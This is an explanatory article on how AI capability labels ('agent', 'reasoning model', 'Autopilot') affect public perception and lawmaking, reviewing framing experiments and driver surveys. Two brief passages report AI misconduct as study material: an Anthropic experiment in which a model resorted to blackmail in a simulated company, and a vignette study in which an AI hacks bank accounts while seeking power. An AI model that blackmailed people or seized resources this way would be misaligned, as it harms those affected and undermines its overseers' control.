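# How commercial labels for AI capabilities affect public perception and regulation

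## What capability labels are and how they can mislead

A capability label is a short name that describes what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as "agent", "reasoning model" or "copilot". "Open source AI" is included here, although it describes what people may do with a system rather than what the system can do. Companies put these labels on products, journalists repeat them, researchers use them in paper titles, and some appear in statutes. Few of the people who rely on a label can examine the system behind it, so critics worry that buyers trust products, and legislators regulate them, based on their names rather than on evidence.

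Most products that carry these labels run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by predicting a fragment of a word, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, so much of the argument over "open source AI" is about who gets them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and it appeals to legislators because they can write it into law as a number.

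The labels mostly describe what engineers have built around a language model, or how they have trained it to write. A "reasoning model" writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with some independence. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which a program generates text, checks it for a request to use a tool, calls the tool, stores the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The same model weights can serve in a chatbot and in an agent. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), which compares how regulators and companies define such systems, therefore concludes that a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with permission to change a live database has considerable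 agency.

### Three meanings of one word

A label can have different technical, commercial and legal meanings. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives the technical meaning of "agent" among people who build software on language models as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The commercial meaning is richer, with Google telling customers that its agents "show reasoning, planning, and memory" and can make decisions, learn and adapt.

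Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, covers agents as "AI systems", which it defines as machine-based systems that have varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Whether the Act applies therefore does not depend on the word "agent", though the purpose for which a company intends the system does affect its duties. US state AI laws have their own definitions, and some cover the largest models while others cover particular uses, such as hiring. Consumer-protection law forbids sellers to deceive buyers about any product, so the ordinary buyer's understanding of a label matters legally.

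### Where the labels came from

Some capability labels came from marketing departments, such as "large action model," which began as a product claim. Most of the others were used in research, aviation or software before anyone sold AI under them, though critics often treat capability labels as marketing inventions.

| Label | First users | What it meant | What sellers use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
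| Autopilot | Aviation, in the 1910s | A device that holds an aircraft steady on its course | Tesla's driver assistance |
| Agent | AI researchers, widely by 1994 | A system that selects actions in response to its environment | Language models with tools, and sometimes plain chatbots |
| Large action model | Companies, in 2023 and 2024 | A model that operates other software for the user | The same |
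| Reasoning model | Researchers wrote of machine reasoning for decades; OpenAI made it a product class in 2024 | A model that writes a chain of thought before it answers | Premium models for hard problems |
| Open source AI | Programmers, who adopted "open source" in 1998 | Code that anyone may use, study, change and share | Often, any model with downloadable weights |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | The physicist Mark Gubrud, in 1997 | AI that rivals the human brain across the board | A company's goal or milestone |
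| Super Intelligence | Writers on AI's long-term future, as one word | AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field | Since 2026, the US administration's name for all AI |

Labels that come from research can also mislead. In a 1976 passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He wrote that such a researcher may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested naming the routine "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

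Academics have continued to coin ambitious names. In 2021, researchers at Stanford introduced "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. They wanted the word to carry a warning, since a badly built foundation can bring down a building. But Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reported that some critics thought the name rebranded a controversial technology or gave it too much credit.

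### How "artificial intelligence" got its name

The field's oldest label, "artificial intelligence", comes from a grant application in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed "a 2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College for the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, a mathematician then at Dartmouth, later gave two reasons for the phrase. First, he was disappointed with a volume of papers on machines and thought that he had been collecting with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*, and many of the papers that arrived struck McCarthy as pedestrian. For the summer project, he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), "I wanted to nail the flag to the mast". Second, he explained in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* that he wanted to escape "cybernetics", the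 study of feedback and control that Norbert Wiener led, and to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

LaCroix and colleagues make a stronger claim, that McCarthy picked a provocative label to attract attention and secure funding. McCarthy's own accounts can't rule out that motive, because they are recollections from decades later, and he said he had checked no documents for one of them. The Rockefeller Foundation gave a modest $7,500 of the $15,000 requested, and by McCarthy's account the summer produced no real joint work.

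Not everyone at Dartmouth liked the name "artificial intelligence". Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, and Allen Newell called their own research "complex information processing" for some years. Simon accepted the name in a 1969 footnote, which remains in the third edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996). He wrote that the phrase seemed to be here to stay and that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". He expected it to eventually become an idiom and stop attracting shallow rhetoric.

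Simon also saw problems with the alternatives. His dictionary listed "sham" and "spurious" as synonyms for "artificial", but it defined "simulate", the key word in another of his preferred phrases, as having the appearance of a thing without the reality. "Complex information processing" had no such associations, but it still didn't replace "artificial intelligence". In a later lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, Simon called it "rather bland" beside the challenging claim that the field had something to do with intelligence. The word "artificial" has been slow to lose its association with fakery. When President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in 2026, he complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

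### Four ways to mislead

A capability label can leave a reader with a false belief in four ways.

1. The system lacks the ability. A company sells a scripted customer-service menu as an "AI agent", a practice with its own name, agent washing.
2. The word has no settled meaning. When Willison asked Twitter users to define "agent", he collected 211 definitions, which fell into 13 groups.
3. The reader infers more than the word says. The paper that popularised chain of thought used "reasoning" for the writing of intermediate text, and a reader who sees the word in its title may picture deliberation.
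4. The label understates the system. "Assistant" and "copilot" suggest a helper beside a person who does the work, even on products that write and run code for hours unattended.

These problems have different remedies. Testing a product shows whether it has the ability the seller claims, and publishing a definition settles what an ambiguous word means. Neither does much for readers who infer too much from a label, because they may never have seen the technical definition, even if it is clear. Understatement gets the least attention, perhaps because nobody sues over a product that does more than its name suggests, but it matters for safety because a person who believes that a program only offers suggestions may not check what it has done.

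The same label can understate one aspect of an AI system and overstate another. Percy Liang, one of the Stanford researchers behind the term "foundation model", explained on the website of the company Snorkel AI that the team felt "language model" undersold these systems, which answer questions, extract information and do much else. LaCroix and colleagues object that the term overstates them. To a non-specialist, they write, "language model" suggests a system that captures meaning and the intent to communicate, and scholars still dispute whether these systems do. Liang was referring to the range of tasks a model can perform, and LaCroix and colleagues to how it performs them, so both can be right.

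### Do labels matter?

Writers on the subject take three positions, and the most common is that labels inflate beliefs and distort policy. LaCroix and colleagues develop this position most fully. Most words have several related meanings, usually without harm, but they argue that trouble starts when a technical field gives a familiar word a narrow sense and then uses it in public. The audience hears the familiar meaning, and the speaker can retreat to the narrow one when somebody objects. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". It doesn't require an intent to deceive, only that the confusion is foreseeable and that journals, investors and newspapers all reward the more exciting reading. They accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical history but object that speakers can switch between its narrow technical sense and its richer everyday one.

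Other work applies this argument to lawmaking. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Keller (2024) points out that industry figures dominated the closed-door meetings on AI that the US Senate convened in 2023, and that commercial institutions largely define the vocabulary legislators adopt. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, also criticizes calling AI companies "labs" when much of their research supports products. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recommend avoiding the term "AI" wherever possible. They review military uses including target recommendation, drone swarms and paperwork, and show that an objection to one often doesn't apply to another, though a rule for "military AI" would have to cover them all.

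This position is weakest in its inference from what the wording suggests to what readers believe. LaCroix and colleagues show that a misleading reading is available and that headline writers adopt it, but experiments on whether readers then form false beliefs and act on them have given mixed results. Better wording is also harder to write than critics acknowledge. Osmond and Jego fault the UK's data-protection regulator for describing agents as able to "plan, reason, take actions and learn", on the grounds that a language model only calculates probabilities. Yet their own proposed definition has agents "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". They assembled it from the documentation of six companies that sell AI, so a legislature that adopted it would be using the sellers' vocabulary.

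A second view is that wording matters little compared with substance. McCarthy took this view in replying to a philosopher who had dismissed artificial intelligence as a "category error". He said a researcher wants to know whether there is any particular activity at which computer programs must remain inferior to people. The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dube applied similar reasoning to the "super intelligence" campaign in *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an AFP story published by eNCA. He called the hope that a new name would turn public sentiment "wishful thinking". In the same story, an industry lobbyist predicted that companies would use the term with the administration because the point was not worth a fight. But Dube also thought that "super" would frighten people more than "artificial" does, which implies that a name can at least make public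 opinion worse.

The third position is that shared labels help people coordinate, even when the labels are loose. *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), from the Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), suggests that the lack of a precise definition of AI "probably has helped the field to grow", because researchers could follow a rough sense of direction and get on with the work. McCarthy also found the name useful, recalling that when he and Marvin Minsky asked for an artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, they met enthusiasm "rather than a blank stare". LaCroix and colleagues object to the label for much the same reason, since a name that wins support for a new science also encourages hype.

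Loose labels also cause problems within a research field. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) identifies generic terms such as "AI" and "chatbot" as the biggest source of technical imprecision in research on government use of AI, because scholars study one system and write as if they were describing all of them. It accepts the broad terms when a writer defines them or when a claim holds for every system that learns from data.

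A label's meaning can also become more precise without anyone imposing a definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (August 2025) called for a new definition of a word that companies were using in incompatible ways. A month later Willison, who had avoided the word for years, decided that engineers now agreed on its meaning well enough to communicate with it. He did not say the same of business executives, many of whom still took "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee.

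## What experiments show about wording and beliefs

Researchers can test whether capability labels distort public beliefs. They divide people at random into groups, give each group the same facts about an AI system in different words, and ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ, the wording has produced a framing effect.

Much of the apparent contradiction between experiments on wording comes from differences in what the researchers changed, which was sometimes the noun, sometimes the style of a longer text, and sometimes the claims the text made about AI. In one experiment, replacing a single noun raised trust in a system by more than a point on a seven-point scale. In another, rewriting seven or eight pages so that AI sounded more or less human had no measurable effect on opinions.

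Studies use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer is from the average. If a new wording raises answers by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect, about 58% of the people who read it will score above the average of those who did not.

### Changing the noun

For *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues recruited 397 people, most of them British, through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw one of ten terms that researchers have used for decision-making software, with no description of a product, and rated whatever they took it to mean on scales from 1 to 5.

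The term a person saw accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed, and 14% in how human-like it seemed. "Artificial intelligence" scored highest of the ten terms for human-likeness, at 2.39 compared with 1.76 for "computer program". For competence it scored 4.01, below "computer" (4.23) and "computer program" (4.10) but above "algorithm" (3.74) and "sophisticated statistical model" (3.44).

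The same people also judged whether the thing they had read about would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison led people to treat every term as "not a human", which would hide differences between the terms. But the null result is still useful, because a manager deciding whether software can take over somebody's work makes the same comparison.

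In a second experiment, 622 people read a short scenario about a worker called Chris. In one version, the decision-maker used records of past breakdowns to tell Chris which machine part to check in a factory. In the other, the decision-maker rated his performance at a call centre from the content and tone of his calls. The scenario called the decision-maker either "a manager" or one of six terms for software. Participants rated how fair the arrangement was and how much they trusted it, on scales from 1 to 7.

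| Decision-maker | Trust, rating performance | Trust, assigning repairs | Fairness, rating performance | Fairness, assigning repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
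| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

When the task was rating a person's performance, the term "artificial intelligence" ranked last on both trust and fairness. "Sophisticated statistical model" scored 1.19 points higher on trust, a large effect of about one standard deviation. When the task was assigning repairs in a factory, "sophisticated statistical model" ranked last and the gaps between terms shrank. The task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was twice as high for assigning repairs as for judging a person.

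The true differences between terms are probably smaller than these. Each combination of term and task had only 40 to 48 readers, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. With groups that small, the differences that reach significance tend to be exaggerated. The researchers measured fairness and trust with one question each. When they measured perceived justice with seven questions, the choice of term had no effect.

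The scenarios came from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, who found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager for the factory task. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted the software significantly less than the manager. They conclude that the choice of term can determine whether a finding replicates. But Lee used "algorithm", which was one of those four terms, so something other than the term, possibly just chance, must explain why the two studies got different results for it.

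*Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also found that terms matter, with people reacting more favourably to computers than to robots or "new technologies". A survey of 705 people collected words related to AI, and then an experiment with 552 people tested how those words affected anxiety about the technology.

Changing the adjective has had less effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) compared calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" with calling it "reliable". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) list this study among those that found no overall effect on judgments of AI products. They add that effects may depend on the technology, the wording and the outcome.

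### Changing the claims

Other experiments use the same noun throughout but vary what the text says about AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran one in a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed. One group read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", which the researchers call the "social progress" frame. Another read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", the "Pandora's box" frame. A third group read both claims, and a control group read neither.

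On an index of support for AI from 0 to 4, the social progress group averaged 2.59 and the Pandora's box group, which read a sentence about the end of humanity, averaged 2.41. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.17 standard deviations. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which read no sentence and averaged 2.50.

Pictures alone had no clear effect, but they seemed to reinforce a matching text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence beside images of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening sentence beside film villains such as the Terminator. Everyone, including the control group, had first read a definition of AI that used anthropomorphic language (wording that attributes human traits or abilities to a machine), since it mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves".

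In their first experiment, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026, in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*) had 862 people in Germany read a short news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk. It also described the chatbot in human-like terms, such as warmth and empathy, or in machine-like terms, such as precision and objectivity, or did neither.

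Among people who read the risk version, machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no description. Human-like wording raised it by 0.28 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Among people who read the progress version, machine-like wording had no benefit. The researchers think the cues reassured readers whom the risk article had worried and added nothing for readers who were already at ease.

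This result runs against the usual criticism that human-like descriptions inflate trust, since making the chatbot sound like a machine raised trust more. But "precise" and "objective" are also compliments, so readers may simply have been responding to a claim about the system's quality.

In the second experiment, 868 people read a progress or risk article and then chatted with a real chatbot about a different subject, brain–computer interfaces. The article's framing no longer had a direct effect on trust. Some people talked to "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm manner, and others to "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and a terse manner. People felt a stronger personal relationship with Kai, by 0.54 points, but did not trust its information more. A conversation gives people direct evidence about a system, so they may rely less on how it is described.

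The data from both experiments are noisier than you would expect from the sample sizes. The researchers originally planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three quarters of the participants, so they relaxed it to five blocks before analysing the results.

### Changing the style

The critics mostly object to style, such as verbs that describe a machine as "thinking" or "deciding". *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such language raises trust. The researchers consider the language harmful, so they had no reason to favor a null result.

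Researchers invented sixteen products in eight pairs, including recommendation systems, delivery vehicles and legal advisers. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one that used human-like language and one that avoided it. Each of 954 participants saw all eight pairs, and in every pair one product had the human-like pitch and the other did not. Participants chose which of the two they would trust more for themselves, which would give its users better output, or both.

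When thinking of their own use, participants chose the product with the human-like pitch 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times, a split of 51% to 49%. The split was almost the same when they were asked about users in general, and neither difference was significant. If every choice is treated as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so any overall preference was slight at most.

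Wording did affect preferences for some kinds of product. People preferred the human-like pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants. For the two legal products, they preferred the human-like pitch for one and the plain pitch for the other. The researchers ran dozens of comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so a few would have come out significant by chance. The result for personal assistants is more credible than the rest because it recurred when the researchers changed the type of human-like language.

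Participants' comments show that plain language can mislead too. One pitch described an email assistant called Cameron as running on "artificial intelligence", and the other described it as running on "automatic pattern matching". One person who read the second pitch said they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that it was one. Another preferred a legal product because its description did not mention neural networks. The forced choice also hides distrust, since several people said they had picked the lesser of two evils.

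Hou and colleagues ran a longer test. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 people in the United States with no computer science background and randomly assigned each to one of five packets of articles. Two packets covered large language models and used the same three sources: an explainer by Cloudflare, a feature from *MIT Technology Review*, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. Two others covered recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

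For each subject, the researchers edited one packet to sound more human-like and the other less so. They changed verbs, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of "thinking" about it, and grammar, so that people use AI to craft content instead of AI crafting it.

Participants first answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. They then read their packet and took a nine-question comprehension test. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven right, which left 815 people. Finally, participants answered a second set of questions on the same subjects. The researchers calculated how much each person's answers had changed and compared the average change for the human-like packets with the average change for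 the plain ones.

The fifth packet, "Doomsday", contained unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and an Anthropic study in which a model resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. It was included to check whether one reading session could change readers' minds at all, because if no session could, a null result for style would mean little.

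### How a Bayes factor works

An ordinary significance test can provide evidence of an effect but not of its absence, because a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect the effect. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for either.

A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If the data are six times as probable when wording has no effect as when it has one, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is 6. Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

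To calculate how probable a result would be if wording has an effect, the researchers had to specify how large that effect might be. They assumed a bell curve of possible effects centred on zero, with a width (τ) of half a point for questions with a five-point answer scale.

Their question about whether AI is good for society makes a simple example. Among people who read about language models, the average answer rose by 0.13 points after the human-like packet and by 0.13 after the plain one, so the observed difference was zero. The published figures imply a standard error, the typical chance error in that difference, of about 0.076 points. When the observed difference is zero, the Bayes factor for no effect is:

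√(1 + τ² / s²) = √(1 + 0.5² / 0.076²) ≈ 6.65

Hou and colleagues report a standard error, s, of 6.64. Someone who initially thought an effect and no effect were equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 87%.

The result depends on τ, the width of the curve of predicted effects. With the same data, the published factor falls to 3.43 at half the width and rises to 9.90 at one and a half times the width. A wide curve predicts sizeable effects, so their absence counts heavily against it. A hypothesis that wording shifts opinions by only around 0.05 points would give a factor of about 1.2, which is inconclusive. The evidence therefore counts against moderate effects but does not rule out very small ones.

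### What the 2026 experiment found, and what it could miss

With both subjects pooled, Bayes factors of 3.8 to 9.2 favoured no effect of style on twelve of the thirteen outcomes. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, judgments about whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on the rest. Among the inconclusive results, the evidence on whether AI will match teachers leaned towards an effect, but the Bayes factor was only 1.6.

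The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet did change their views. On the five-point scale, they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on average than before (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor of 36.87). The first Bayes factor is so large because the evidence for a change was very strong, but the change itself was less than half a point.

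The researchers compared Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, and the questions on safety testing were different before and after reading. But readers of the other four packets answered the same questions as the Doomsday readers and became slightly more confident in testing, by 0.13 to 0.27 points, so the change in questions can't explain the fall among Doomsday readers.

Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading, and the researchers counted the human-like expressions. They report strong evidence that the Doomsday packet increased people's use of these expressions, but the factor they give, 2.67, is inconclusive by their own standard. The style of the other packets made no clear difference to how people wrote.

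This study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.21 standard deviations or more between its two pooled groups, which had 366 and 352 readers. A standard test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, and the standard error here was √(1/366 + 1/352), or 0.075 standard deviations. For language models alone, with 175 and 162 readers, the smallest reliably detectable difference was about 0.31 standard deviations.

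Real effects are still possible. The opposite claims in the Bingaman survey produced a difference of 0.17, and a comparison of the pooled groups would have failed to detect an effect of that size more than a third of the time, and an effect of 0.1 about three-quarters of the time. A shift of 0.1 would be too small to notice in one person, but it could turn an even split in public opinion into one of about 54 to 46. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,570 readers in each group.

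Hou and colleagues add that effects might build up through repeated exposure, which a single session can't show. Earlier exposure might also have hidden an effect. Nearly nine in ten of their participants had already used a chatbot, and all had lived through years of headlines about machines that think. If such language had already shaped their beliefs, reading a few pages with or without it would do little to change them.

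The plain style may also have been harder to follow. The researchers excluded 38 of the 200 people who read the plain packet on language models, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the human-like one. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the misunderstandings that Inie and colleagues found. Anyone who proposes replacing familiar labels with technical ones should check whether the new labels are harder to understand.

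### Changing what the system does

People do respond strongly to a system's autonomy when a text describes it as a fact. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to apportion causation and blame in a scenario where an AI hacked bank accounts. Three groups of 52 to 56 people read versions that differed in how much the AI had decided for itself.

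In the low-autonomy version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the medium version, the user asked it only to make money, and the AI chose hacking as the method. In the high version, the AI also chose the goal, because it was seeking power. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

| Version | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses goal and method | 47.4 | 86.7 |
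| User chooses goal, AI chooses method | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Once the AI chose the method, participants shifted blame from the user to the AI. Letting it choose the goal too made no further difference. Judgments of causation followed the same pattern. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause. Adding the developer to the story reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the user, but not the responsibility they assigned to the AI.

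Hou and colleagues also asked people to rank the responsibility of users, developers and AI systems. Their human-like packets repeatedly made AI the grammatical subject of its actions, but the packets' style did not change the rankings, with Bayes factors of 6.4 to 7.3 in favor of no effect. Readers held AI more responsible when the text said that it decided to rob a bank, but not when the text said that it "crafts" a text.

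### Why the results differ

A term seems to matter most when readers have little other information. Participants in Langer and colleagues' first experiment saw only a term, and those in the second saw a term and a few sentences, while Hou and colleagues gave people several pages of explanation. Langer and colleagues expect that a term would have less effect if readers also learned, for example, that the system was right 95% of the time. App listings, headlines and bill titles are closer to the short texts in Langer and colleagues' experiments than to several pages of explanation, so the null result for long articles does not show that terms are harmless there.

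The choice of noun also seems to matter more when people are uneasy about a machine doing the job at all. In Langer and colleagues' study, the choice of term made the most difference when the task was judging a worker's performance, and the machine-like wording in the German article helped only when the article stressed risk.

Wording affects people's views in some settings, but not in the pattern that critics of AI hype would predict. "Artificial intelligence" lowered trust in a performance review, and sounding like a machine helped a chatbot more than sounding like a person. The experiments also mostly measured attitudes such as trust, fairness and support, while the critics' main worry is that people overestimate what systems can do. The evidence on that is mixed. Langer and colleagues found that "artificial intelligence" suggested more competence than "algorithm" but no more than "computer".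 Wording had little or no effect when questions compared systems with humans, on the thirteen tasks and on whether AI will match doctors and teachers. None of the experiments measured whether people then relied too much on a real system.

None of them isolates the label "agent" or "reasoning model" either. Hou and colleagues' packets come closest for "reasoning model". The human-like version of OpenAI's announcement introduces "a new series of reasoning models", and the plain version "a new series of models". But the plain version still mentions "enhanced reasoning functions", and both groups took a comprehension test in which a correct answer described "an in-depth reasoning process". Both versions also report that the new model solved 83% of the problems in a mathematics olympiad qualifying exam, against 13% for earlier models, so readers of either version had good reason to think that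 the model was better at hard problems.

The closest evidence on the word "agent" is a later experiment by Carro and Lagnado, which split the AI into a language model and an agentic component. Participants judged the agentic component the greater cause of the harm. But the two components also had different places in the chain of events, so the judgment may reflect only what each one did, not the word. The bank-hacking results suggest that if buyers take "agent" as a factual claim that a product chooses its own methods, the label could change whom they blame when something goes wrong. Testing that would require giving people the same account of an incident and changing only the product's name.

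## "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Researchers have studied the names of driver-assistance systems more directly than "agent" or "reasoning model". They have changed only a system's name and asked drivers what it could safely do, and they have questioned regular users of such systems. A state regulator has also ruled that two of Tesla's names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", were misleading. Tesla has used the first since 2014 and the second since 2016 for software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road.

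"Autopilot" is a fair name for Tesla's system in the word's original sense, because an aircraft's autopilot works under a crew that stays responsible for the flight. The name misleads people who think an autopilot replaces the pilot. "Full Self-Driving" can mislead even a careful reader, because its plain meaning is that the car drives itself.

### The levels of driving automation

Regulators compare these names with the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) standard J3016, which sorts systems into six levels by how the car and the person share the driving.

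| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road constantly and step in whenever needed |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions, and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing while the system is driving |
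| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

"Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" are both Level 2 systems. They can follow a motorway for an hour without trouble, but may then make a mistake without warning that only an attentive driver will catch. A California bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1315* (2026), describes Level 2 as automation that requires the driver to stay engaged throughout and remain responsible for the driving. The bill counts a vehicle as autonomous only from Level 3 upwards.

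The levels classify a system by what its maker relies on the driver to do, not by how well the car drives. A Level 2 system that improved until it made one serious mistake in 100,000 miles would still be Level 2 if its maker relied on the driver to catch that mistake. Better software can therefore make "Full Self-Driving" sound more accurate without changing what the driver has to do.

### What drivers inferred from the names

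In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems then on sale. According to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*, participants were given only the systems' names, not their makers or any other information. Each person said whether particular behaviours would be safe while using each of two systems, chosen at random from the five.

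InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48% of survey respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% for Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist" and 27% for Cadillac's "Super Cruise". Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* gives 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist", from Audi and Acura. Each respondent was asked about two of five names, which gives about 800 answers per name, so the 15-point gap between "Autopilot" and "ProPILOT Assist" has a margin of error of about 5 points.

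More people also thought each of the other behaviours in the survey was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other system, and many of the differences were statistically significant, according to IIHS text quoted by Young (2019) in *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common*. About 6% of people thought they could safely nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other systems. A few people give absurd answers to any survey, so the 3% may be mostly noise, and the name itself probably persuaded only a few in a hundred that they could sleep.

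The names were a poor guide to how the systems differed. According to the IIHS text in The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019), all five systems required constant attention, and four of them, including "Autopilot", warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel. "Super Cruise" instead used a camera to check that the driver was looking at the road. Nearly half of the participants thought hands-free driving was safe with "Autopilot", which warned against it, but only about a quarter thought so of "Super Cruise", the one system built to allow it.

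The IIHS survey measured overestimation directly by asking people what a system would let them do, whereas the wording experiments mostly measured trust in AI or support for it. But participants were given only a name, and names have their largest effects when people have no other information. Tesla made a related objection, telling Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. It added that anyone opposed to the name "Autopilot" would presumably oppose "automobile" too.

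### What users of the systems believed

*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a later IIHS survey that answers part of Tesla's objection by questioning regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist. These drivers had seen the warnings and knew how the cars behaved, but many still treated them as self-driving.

The ranking among users, however, differed from the ranking among people who knew only the names, for whom "Autopilot" had produced the most confidence, followed by "ProPILOT Assist" and then "Super Cruise". Super Cruise owners were the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe in ordinary driving became safe with the system on, followed by Autopilot owners and then ProPILOT Assist owners.

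Autopilot owners did not come first this time, which suggests that the name was not the main cause of overconfidence. The IIHS offers several other explanations. Super Cruise commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping, and the system did allow hands-free driving, so some of its owners' confidence was justified. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were also men, which may have affected the answers. The IIHS still thinks that names contributed, since "Autopilot" brings airliners to mind and "ProPILOT Assist" suggests help for a driver.

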